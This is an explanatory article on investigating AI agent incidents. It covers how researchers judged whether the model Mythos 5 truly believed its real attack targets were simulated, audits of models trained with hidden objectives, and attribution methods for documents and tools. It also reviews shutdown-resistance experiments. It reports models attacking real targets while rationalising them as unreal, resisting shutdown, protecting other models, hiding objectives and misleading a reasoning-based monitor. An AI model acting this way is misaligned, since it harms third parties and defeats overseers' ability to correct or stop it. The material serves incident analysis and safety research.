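Anthropic says the activations of Mythos 5 weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs, but that this evidence is inconclusive on its own. Researchers used the template lens to look for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in the model's activations during sentences that described the environment as simulated. These words registered at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. In a 20-token sentence, that difference is less than one token.

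Mythos 5 called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's explanation indicated that something was real. The model had not used the word "real" or questioned the simulation in the surrounding text, so the NLA was not simply repeating the model's words. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

But "real" is ambiguous. A payment page can be "real" in the sense that it loaded properly and has working fields, even if no money would change hands. The NLA may also have added the word, since the payment company exists and a language model could easily associate it with being real.

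Running the same count in an environment that really is simulated would help interpret the 19%. If the NLA indicated "real" about as often there, we could infer nothing about unspoken doubt from that figure. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incident but did not run the same extensive follow-up analyses on them.

Anthropic also looked for rationalisation in the models' answers to its questions. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 reported that its actions were harmless and the environment simulated, 103 (4%) produced a stable signal, such as an NLA explanation that the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this phrase may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued.

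For the internal research model, researchers made a comparison that could address this objection. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a real target. It nonetheless continued in 210 of those, and 10 of the 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. If that comparison used only the 15 remaining answers, though, it is very weak. Even if such answers showed the signal just as often as the others, the chance of finding none in 15 would be

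$$\left(1-\frac{10}{210}\right)^{15}\approx 0.48.$$

The strongest evidence about Mythos 5 therefore comes from the fresh copies and the altered transcripts, neither of which requires interpreting activations. Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience with them, and is less certain about the results of reruns and interpretability tools. That ranking is surprising after an incident in which the reasoning text misled the company. Reasoning text also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

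### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also tried to find out why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, but found no single cause. It did have evidence that investigators of the Hugging Face attack lacked, because it had trained two versions of the model. One version's training included early tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because staff found it more usable and its alignment test results were only slightly worse, but now calls leaving them out a mistake.

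A later experiment supports that view. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. They measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The average score was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the version trained with the broader set. This is good evidence that the extra training reduces the behaviour, but it does not establish where the behaviour came from.

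Mythos 5 may have learned to dismiss websites and applications as unreal because many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website or application was not real. The same habit would be dangerous on the open internet. But the behaviour became rarer during training, so there is no sign that training consistently rewarded it.

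Activations were less useful for finding the cause. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the version from before the final stages of training and found that cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. Researchers struggled to link these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better and found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

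### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain what Mythos 5 represented when it published the package, so researchers can't use the incident to check whether these tools give correct answers. They can check by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking people who don't know the objective to find it with the tools.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an audit of a model with a hidden objective. The model had been trained to give whatever answers it predicted would get high ratings from the scoring models used in training, even when users would not want those answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective. This shows that access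 helps, but the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the value of examining activations.

AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which they do not disclose when asked. An AI agent audited them using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that prompted the model in many ways and needed no access to its weights. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's conclusions.

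These audits resemble only part of an incident investigation. A hidden objective affects many answers, so an auditor who misses it in one conversation may find it in the next. But whether Mythos 5 doubted the simulation at action 82 is a question about one moment in one run. Researchers could test the tools on this kind of question by training a model to hold a known belief about its environment while writing the opposite, then measuring how often an NLA recovers the belief.

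### Reading a whole run

The verbalizer works on the activations at one token, while the agents in the breaches each worked for 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. A researcher who reads explanations for only the most interesting tokens will get an unrepresentative picture of the run.

During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used software to screen transcripts before people reviewed them. It periodically sampled transcripts, recorded the highest activation of each relevant feature in each one, and flagged a transcript if any of these values was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

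This finds cases that nobody would otherwise have looked at, but it can also flag many ordinary transcripts. With 50 unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold by chance. Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but long transcripts also have more chances to reach a high value. The results then depend on how well Claude sorts the flagged transcripts, and an AI analyst can misjudge a transcript, as Wijk and colleagues found.

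### Who chooses the evidence

Anthropic decided which concepts to look for, and an automated process matched them to features. Another model wrote the verbal summaries, and automated graders judged many of the results. An error at any of these stages could make a feature for computer security, for example, look like evidence of guilt. Anthropic's main safeguard is to take a concept more seriously if both the NLA and the template lens indicate it. Such agreement makes an invented detail less likely, but both tools analyse the same activations, so both may respond to the topic of the text instead of the model's attitude to it. Anthropic trusts the graders most for comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict affects both sides.

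Anthropic also chose which sessions to publish. We can't learn from a few striking sessions how often a model breaks a rule while representing it as a rule, or how often the same features are active during harmless work. Anthropic presents its examples as case studies and notes that most came from earlier versions of the model. It has published rates for one related question, how often the model represents a situation as a test without saying so. In its simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and the model left it unspoken in most of them. In ordinary programming work, seven of about 2,700 turns showed this awareness. Comparing rates for "policy violation" or "concealment" in the same way would make the individual cases much easier to weigh.

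Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but computing activations from the transcript requires the model's weights. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. In July it had described the planned model access as "sampling access", which allows reruns but does not by itself let METR examine activations.

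METR's earlier review had a similar limit. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR can check a developer's summary of a model's reasoning against the raw text, but it would need the activations, or tools that read them, to check a claim about doubt that the model did not put into words.

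The UK test runs are the closest thing to an outside check. In August AISI could not say when Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real. It published a further investigation on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the model often continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. When asked, it often acknowledged that proceeding could cause harm. AISI also found that the model frequently treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions.

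AISI thus reached much the same view of Mythos 5 as Anthropic had in September, from a different incident. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This supports the judgement that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless and makes a simple mistake about the environment less likely as an explanation. Kumari's evidence covers the model's actions and its answers to questions, so it does not replicate the readings of the model's activations.

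## Changing the input and running the agent again

Anthropic's researchers altered the Mythos 5 transcript and let the model continue. Investigators can test other agents in the same way, by removing a document, tool or instruction, running the agent again and checking whether its behavior changes. Researchers have used such tests to find out which retrieved text shaped an answer and why models interfere with attempts to switch them off.

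### Which document shaped the answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out an early method for scoring the text in a model's context. It has four steps:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences, and keep the model's original answer.
2. Delete a random selection of the sentences and calculate the probability that the model would give the same answer from the rest.
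3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the list of sentences present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its attribution score.

The formula predicts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a sum of weights can take any value while a probability $p$ must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure favours formulas with mostly zero weights, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough, whereas deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 deletions.

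Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small open models on question answering and news summaries. Deleting the sentences with the highest scores lowered the probability of the answer more than deleting sentences picked by simpler methods, such as similarity to the answer. They also planted malicious instructions, and the method ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. In the EchoLeak case, a tool like this might have identified the email as the source of the leak without explaining why Copilot's model followed its instructions.

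ContextCite measures how likely the original answer would be with less context. It doesn't generate a new answer, so an investigator can't use it to see what the model would do instead. It also requires the probability the model assigns to a particular text, which a customer using the model over an API may not be able to get.

A high score for an input may show only that it supplied a name the agent needed for a tool call. If an investigator deleted the search result that contained the payroll spreadsheet's name, the probability that the agent opens that file would fall almost to zero, because the model would no longer have the name. The search result would therefore get a very high score. A score for the unreadable invoice would be more informative, because the agent could still open the spreadsheet without the invoice.

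### A correct citation can name the wrong source

When a model cites a source, a reader can check whether the source supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this "corroborative" attribution and distinguish it from "contributive" attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the model to write the statement. An accurately cited source can support a statement without having caused the model to write it.

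Suppose the purchasing agent had found the price of 14.20 euros in a confidential email, then found it again in the price list and cited only the list. The citation would be correct. But if the firm deleted the price list from the agent's context and reran the final step, the agent would probably still answer 14.20, because the email would still be there.

A sentence can also influence an answer that no source supports, as when a model misreads the sentence and answers wrongly. If the answer came from the model's training data, deleting any one source should make little difference. To catch errors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model detected its mistakes better this way than when it had the whole context.

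### Sharing credit between documents

Deleting one document at a time can miss a document's influence if another document contains the same information. Suppose an agent gives a certain price with probability 0.2 when it has neither of two documents, 0.8 when it has only one and 0.9 when it has both. Deleting one document lowers the probability by only 0.1, so an investigator who tests each separately might conclude that neither mattered much, even though deleting both lowers it by 0.7.

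Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide that 0.7 between the documents. The idea is to add the documents one at a time in every possible order and average what each one adds. For document $i$ out of $n$ documents,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all the documents, $S$ is a set that leaves out document $i$, and $v(S)$ is the result when the agent has only the documents in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the documents in $S$ come before $i$. With two documents, each comes first in half of the orders, so

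$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.8) = 0.35.$$

The two scores add up to 0.7, the total effect. This is fairer to the documents than the 0.1 from single deletions, but very different situations can produce the same scores:

| Situation | Neither | Either one | Both | Shapley value of each | Cost of deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document is nearly enough | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
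| Each adds the same amount | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The agent needs both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

A firm that wants to prevent the behaviour needs to know which row applies, because removing one document barely helps in the first row and completely solves the problem in the third. With only two or three documents, reporting the result for every combination is therefore better than condensing the results into Shapley values.

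### Scoring an agent's tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to tools. The method runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and compares each answer with the agent's answer when it had every tool. To compare two answers, it converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. That similarity is $v(S)$. The method needs no access to weights or probabilities, so a customer can use it over an API.

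The number of subsets doubles with each added tool. Eight tools have 256 subsets. Horovicz reduces these to about 130 runs by removing each tool on its own and then sampling half of the remaining subsets. At the same sampling rate, 20 tools would need more than half a million runs.

Horovicz tested the method on GPT-4o-mini with questions about arithmetic, share prices and general knowledge, each of which had one obviously suitable tool.

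| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the scoring three times on nine questions | the expected tool always came first, and the scores had an average similarity of 0.945 between repeats |
| Remove the tool with the highest or lowest score | similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 or 0.05 |
| Add four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm clock | the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07 |
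| Ask questions from three fields with six tools available | the expected tool came first 86% of the time |

The second test is partly circular. A tool gets a high score because removing it changes the answer, so we should expect removing a high-scoring tool to change the answer. The results with irrelevant tools are better evidence, because Horovicz knew in advance which tool should rank first. That tool ranked first in six of the seven questions.

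The score measures influence on the answer, whether or not the answer was right. A calculator that returned a wrong result would score as highly as one that worked. This would be useful to an investigator tracing an error, but a high score doesn't show that a tool is helping.

Horovicz acknowledges that the method doesn't measure how tools work together or the order in which an agent calls them. In the payroll run, the agent used the same file-reading tool for the contract, the invoice and the salaries, so a high score for that tool would not show which file had mattered. To find that out, the firm would have to rerun the agent with individual files removed.

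### Comparing attribution with labelled transcripts

*From Features to Actions* compared attribution scores with a method that labels errors in whole transcripts. The transcripts came from an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini that handled 50 airline customer-service requests and one running on GPT-4.1 that did 33 research tasks on the web. GPT-5 read each transcript, without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and marked whether the agent had failed any of six standards. The standards included choosing suitable tools and keeping track of the state of the task, such as what a booking currently contains.

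In the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this error and 73.5% of those without it. Only two web runs succeeded, so comparisons between failed and successful web runs are very weak evidence. The clearest sign of failure in those tasks was a poor choice of tool, which occurred in 48% of failed runs and neither successful one.

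For the comparison, the researchers fitted a small statistical model that predicted success on the airline tasks from the six labels, then used SHAP to score each label's importance. Departing from the user's goal scored highest, followed by losing track of the state and making invalid tool calls. They conclude that SHAP can rank the kinds of error associated with failure across many runs, but can't show where a particular run went wrong. The labelled transcripts can show this because each label refers to something the agent did.

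This result is weaker evidence against attribution than it seems, because SHAP was explaining the small statistical model instead of the agent. The six labels also contained no information about individual steps or documents, so no method could have located a mistake from them. A fairer comparison would delete documents or tool results from the agent's context and check whether the resulting scores pointed to the mistake.

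The labels also have weaknesses. Airline runs with invalid tool calls succeeded more often than runs without them, 70% to 57%. The study suggests that these were minor errors the agent could recover from, perhaps while attempting something more complex. That is plausible, but the correlation alone reveals little about the cause. The number of runs is also small, and the counts don't quite agree. The success rates for the labels imply 31 successful airline runs, but the study reports 28 elsewhere.

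Neither method involved rerunning the agent, so neither established what caused a failure. If an agent lost track of a booking at step 6, researchers could correct its record, rerun the agent from that step and count how often it succeeded. The study leaves such tests to future work.

### Why models interfere with shutdown

Reruns can also test explanations of what an agent was trying to do. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. The models had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a command to request each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that the next request would shut down the machine. A model could allow the shutdown and leave its task unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

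*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the full results, from more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when the instructions did not mention it. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials.

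In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the strictest instruction was that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 2% of trials with this wording.

Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues did not expect this. Across their experiments, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

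A survival drive would explain the resistance, but so would a strong tendency to finish the task. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two explanations. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
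| Shutdown warning during the task, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| Earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Earlier instruction that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a statement that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

They also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times in each of the last three conditions, and both models always complied.

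Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful interference. The two sets of percentages can't be compared directly, but each can be compared across its own conditions.

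### Which motives the reruns excluded

The reruns rule out a drive to keep running strong enough to override a clear instruction in this test. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The reruns also rule out the idea that any shutdown message provokes resistance, because the models complied once they had finished the task.

Several other motives remain possible. Gemini's reasoning after the warning supports the explanation that it was trying to finish the task. Whenever it failed to comply in the second condition, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. But it also often wrote that the warning might be part of the challenge. It did so in 33% of the noncompliant runs with no earlier instruction and 89% of those with one. The second group was smaller because Gemini complied in most runs with an earlier instruction. A model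 that treats the situation as a puzzle may treat tampering with the shutdown as the intended solution.

The reruns also don't rule out that Gemini has a mild preference for staying on, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. They added the threat of replacement only to an instruction that already produced complete compliance. This tests whether the threat can override a clear order, but it can't reveal a weaker effect. A more sensitive test would add the same threat to the second condition, in which Gemini complied 84% of the time, and check whether compliance fell.

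The successful instruction gave shutdown priority over the maths problems, but it also told the model to keep requesting the next problem. Before this, Gemini had sometimes stopped without making any request because it treated stopping as the way to accept the shutdown, and the strict scoring counted this as a failure. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from telling the model how to comply rather than from settling a conflict between goals.

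Palisade had meanwhile published its own tests with clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test and also found that it worked less well than theirs. Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that a tendency to complete tasks was a large part of the explanation. But they objected to treating one successful instruction as settling the question. Someone who tries enough instructions can probably find one that removes any given behaviour, just as they can find one that produces it.

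The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the result means for safety. In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that interfering with shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behaviour people should worry about. Staying on helps with almost any task, so an agent doesn't need to value its own survival to resist being switched off. Another participant replied that a goal set by a user differs in an important way from one the model brings to every task. If a short instruction can reliably override the user's goal, the problem is much easier to manage.

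Both points are reasonable, and the reruns support the second only for this test. An operator has to know in advance which conflicts to settle. The purchasing agent's instructions, for example, didn't cover what to do if an invoice was unreadable and the only other file was in the Payroll folder.

### A small replication

BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a replication of Palisade's experiment, done as a one-week project on an AI safety course in December 2025. The participant ran Palisade's code with o4-mini 100 times per condition. When the system prompt included the instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in 15% of runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade found in the same condition. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted.

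Chance could explain the difference between 15% and 23.4%, but if the true rate were 23.4%, only about 3% of samples of 100 runs would contain 15 or fewer cases of resistance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall from 15% to zero. If the new instructions had made no difference, the probability of seeing no resistance in 100 runs would have been less than one in a million. The true rate may still be above zero, since even a rate of 3% would produce no cases in about 5% of samples of 100 runs.

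The replication also bears on Thorstad's criticism that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of 13 models, and that most of the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This fits the figures he cites for instructions in the user's message. But o4-mini resisted in a substantial share of trials when the instruction was in the system prompt, where a business would normally put it. His other objections are stronger. Palisade used only one kind of task, and resisting shutdown in it did no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about an agent whose actions could be catastrophic.

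A different experiment suggests that models may also act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the University of California found this "peer preservation" more often when models had information that other models were present. The comparison identifies an influence on the behaviour but not the motive. The researchers suggested that models may be copying human patterns or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Changing the information a model has about the others, such as whether they would lose anything by being shut down, could help separate these explanations.

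### Two agents that differ only in a new case

Even unlimited observation may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in an untested situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an idealised agent and calculates how much its past behaviour can reveal.

They make three main assumptions. The agent acts as if it had a model of what causes what in the world. It chooses the decision that this model predicts will have the best result on average. The model's predictions are correct for every decision in the situations observed so far, a condition they call "grounding". The observer knows how often each outcome follows each decision, but can't examine the agent's model.

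Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Some patients have good blood pressure and others don't, and this affects whether they recover. Now a new drug gives every patient good blood pressure. Two agents could have made exactly the same predictions about every patient so far and still expect different results from the treatments:

| Recovery rate | Both agents, existing patients | Agent A, with the new drug | Agent B, with the new drug |
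|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both agents choose treatment 1 for existing patients. With the new drug, agent A still chooses treatment 1, but agent B switches to treatment 0.

This is possible because only 40% of existing patients have good blood pressure. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half of them, or 20% of all patients, recover with treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were good, so the agent could believe anything about them. It could expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

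The same reasoning gives the general result. Score each outcome from 0 to 1, and let $P_d(z)$ be the observed frequency of condition $z$ (here, good blood pressure) under decision $d$. Let $E_d[Y \mid z]$ be the average score in those cases. If a change makes $z$ true for everyone, the agent's expected score for $d$ must lie between

$$\ell_d = P_d(z)\,E_d[Y \mid z] \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_d = \ell_d + 1 - P_d(z).$$

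An observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ has $\ell_d > u_{d^*}$, meaning that its worst possible score is better than the best possible score for $d^*$. (This is the simplest version, in which the agent has no other information about the individual case.)

Prediction is therefore easier when the new situation resembles common old ones. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and 80% of all patients both had it and recovered with treatment 1, compared with 20% with treatment 0. The recovery rate would then be at least 80% for treatment 1 and at most 30% for treatment 0, so the agent would certainly choose treatment 1.

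Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in more environments can narrow the ranges, as can knowing which factors affect which others. The ranges become wider if the agent's predictions are only approximately correct. If something has changed but nobody knows how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't establish whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that the outcome would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. It can partly establish whether the agent expects its decisions to cause harm.

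These limits describe the worst case, because the proof allows every model of the world that fits the observations, however strange. Training may make some of these models much more likely than others, so real agents could be more predictable. On the other hand, language models may not consistently choose the action they expect to be best, and an observer never has complete data.

A rerun shows what the agent does in a case nobody had observed. Google DeepMind's tests established whether Gemini would accept shutdown under a clear instruction with a threat of replacement, at least for this set of maths problems. They don't show what it would do if it were managing a real company's servers and had good reason to think the threat was real. Thorstad is right that Palisade's results don't show that a model would resist shutdown when its actions could be catastrophic, but Google DeepMind's results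 don't show that it would comply either.

### Practical obstacles

Reruns need large samples because an agent's choices vary by chance. An investigator needs about 400 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall from 50% to 40% in how often an agent opens a file, and about 1,500 of each to detect a fall from 3% to 1.5%. That many runs is practical when each involves solving a few maths problems, but some of the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for more than a day.

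Chance also affects attribution scores. Horovicz compares every answer with a single answer that the agent gave when it had all its tools. If the agent ran again with the same tools, it might word its answer differently, which would lower the similarity slightly. Such a change in wording could explain the whole drop of 0.05 from removing the least important tool. Running the unchanged agent several times would show how large a difference to expect from wording alone.

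Long runs also tend to diverge early. If an agent has a 90% chance of repeating its recorded action at each step, about 12% of reruns will match the original for 20 steps. In the rest, the agent may never reach the decision the investigator wants to study. Investigators usually therefore restore the recorded context just before that decision and run the agent from there.

Changing the input and rerunning the agent works well for what *From Features to Actions* describes as fast failures, in which one wrong choice ruins the run. Slow failures are harder, because an early misunderstanding grows over many steps until the agent can't recover. If investigators restart the agent just before the final error, the misunderstanding is already in its context, and the agent will probably fail again whatever they change. They have to try several earlier starting points to find the latest one from which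 the agent still usually succeeds.

Live websites can also change between the original run and the rerun. If the owner of a government portal has fixed the flaw that let an agent in, the agent will be refused a file it previously received. Investigators also can't send an agent to break into someone's website again to learn why it did so the first time. They can supply recorded results instead, but only for requests the agent made in the original run. If it requests anything else, they have to invent a reply or build a copy of the site. A copy may leave out details that affected the original run, and the model may detect that the site is artificial.

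All of this requires access to the same model, and OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack before the outside investigators arrived. A customer can also lose access when a developer retires a model or replaces it with a new version under the same name. If the firm in the payroll example reran its agent on the new version, it would learn whether the agent now opens the spreadsheet, which would help prevent a repeat. But it could not assume that the old version had acted for the same reason.
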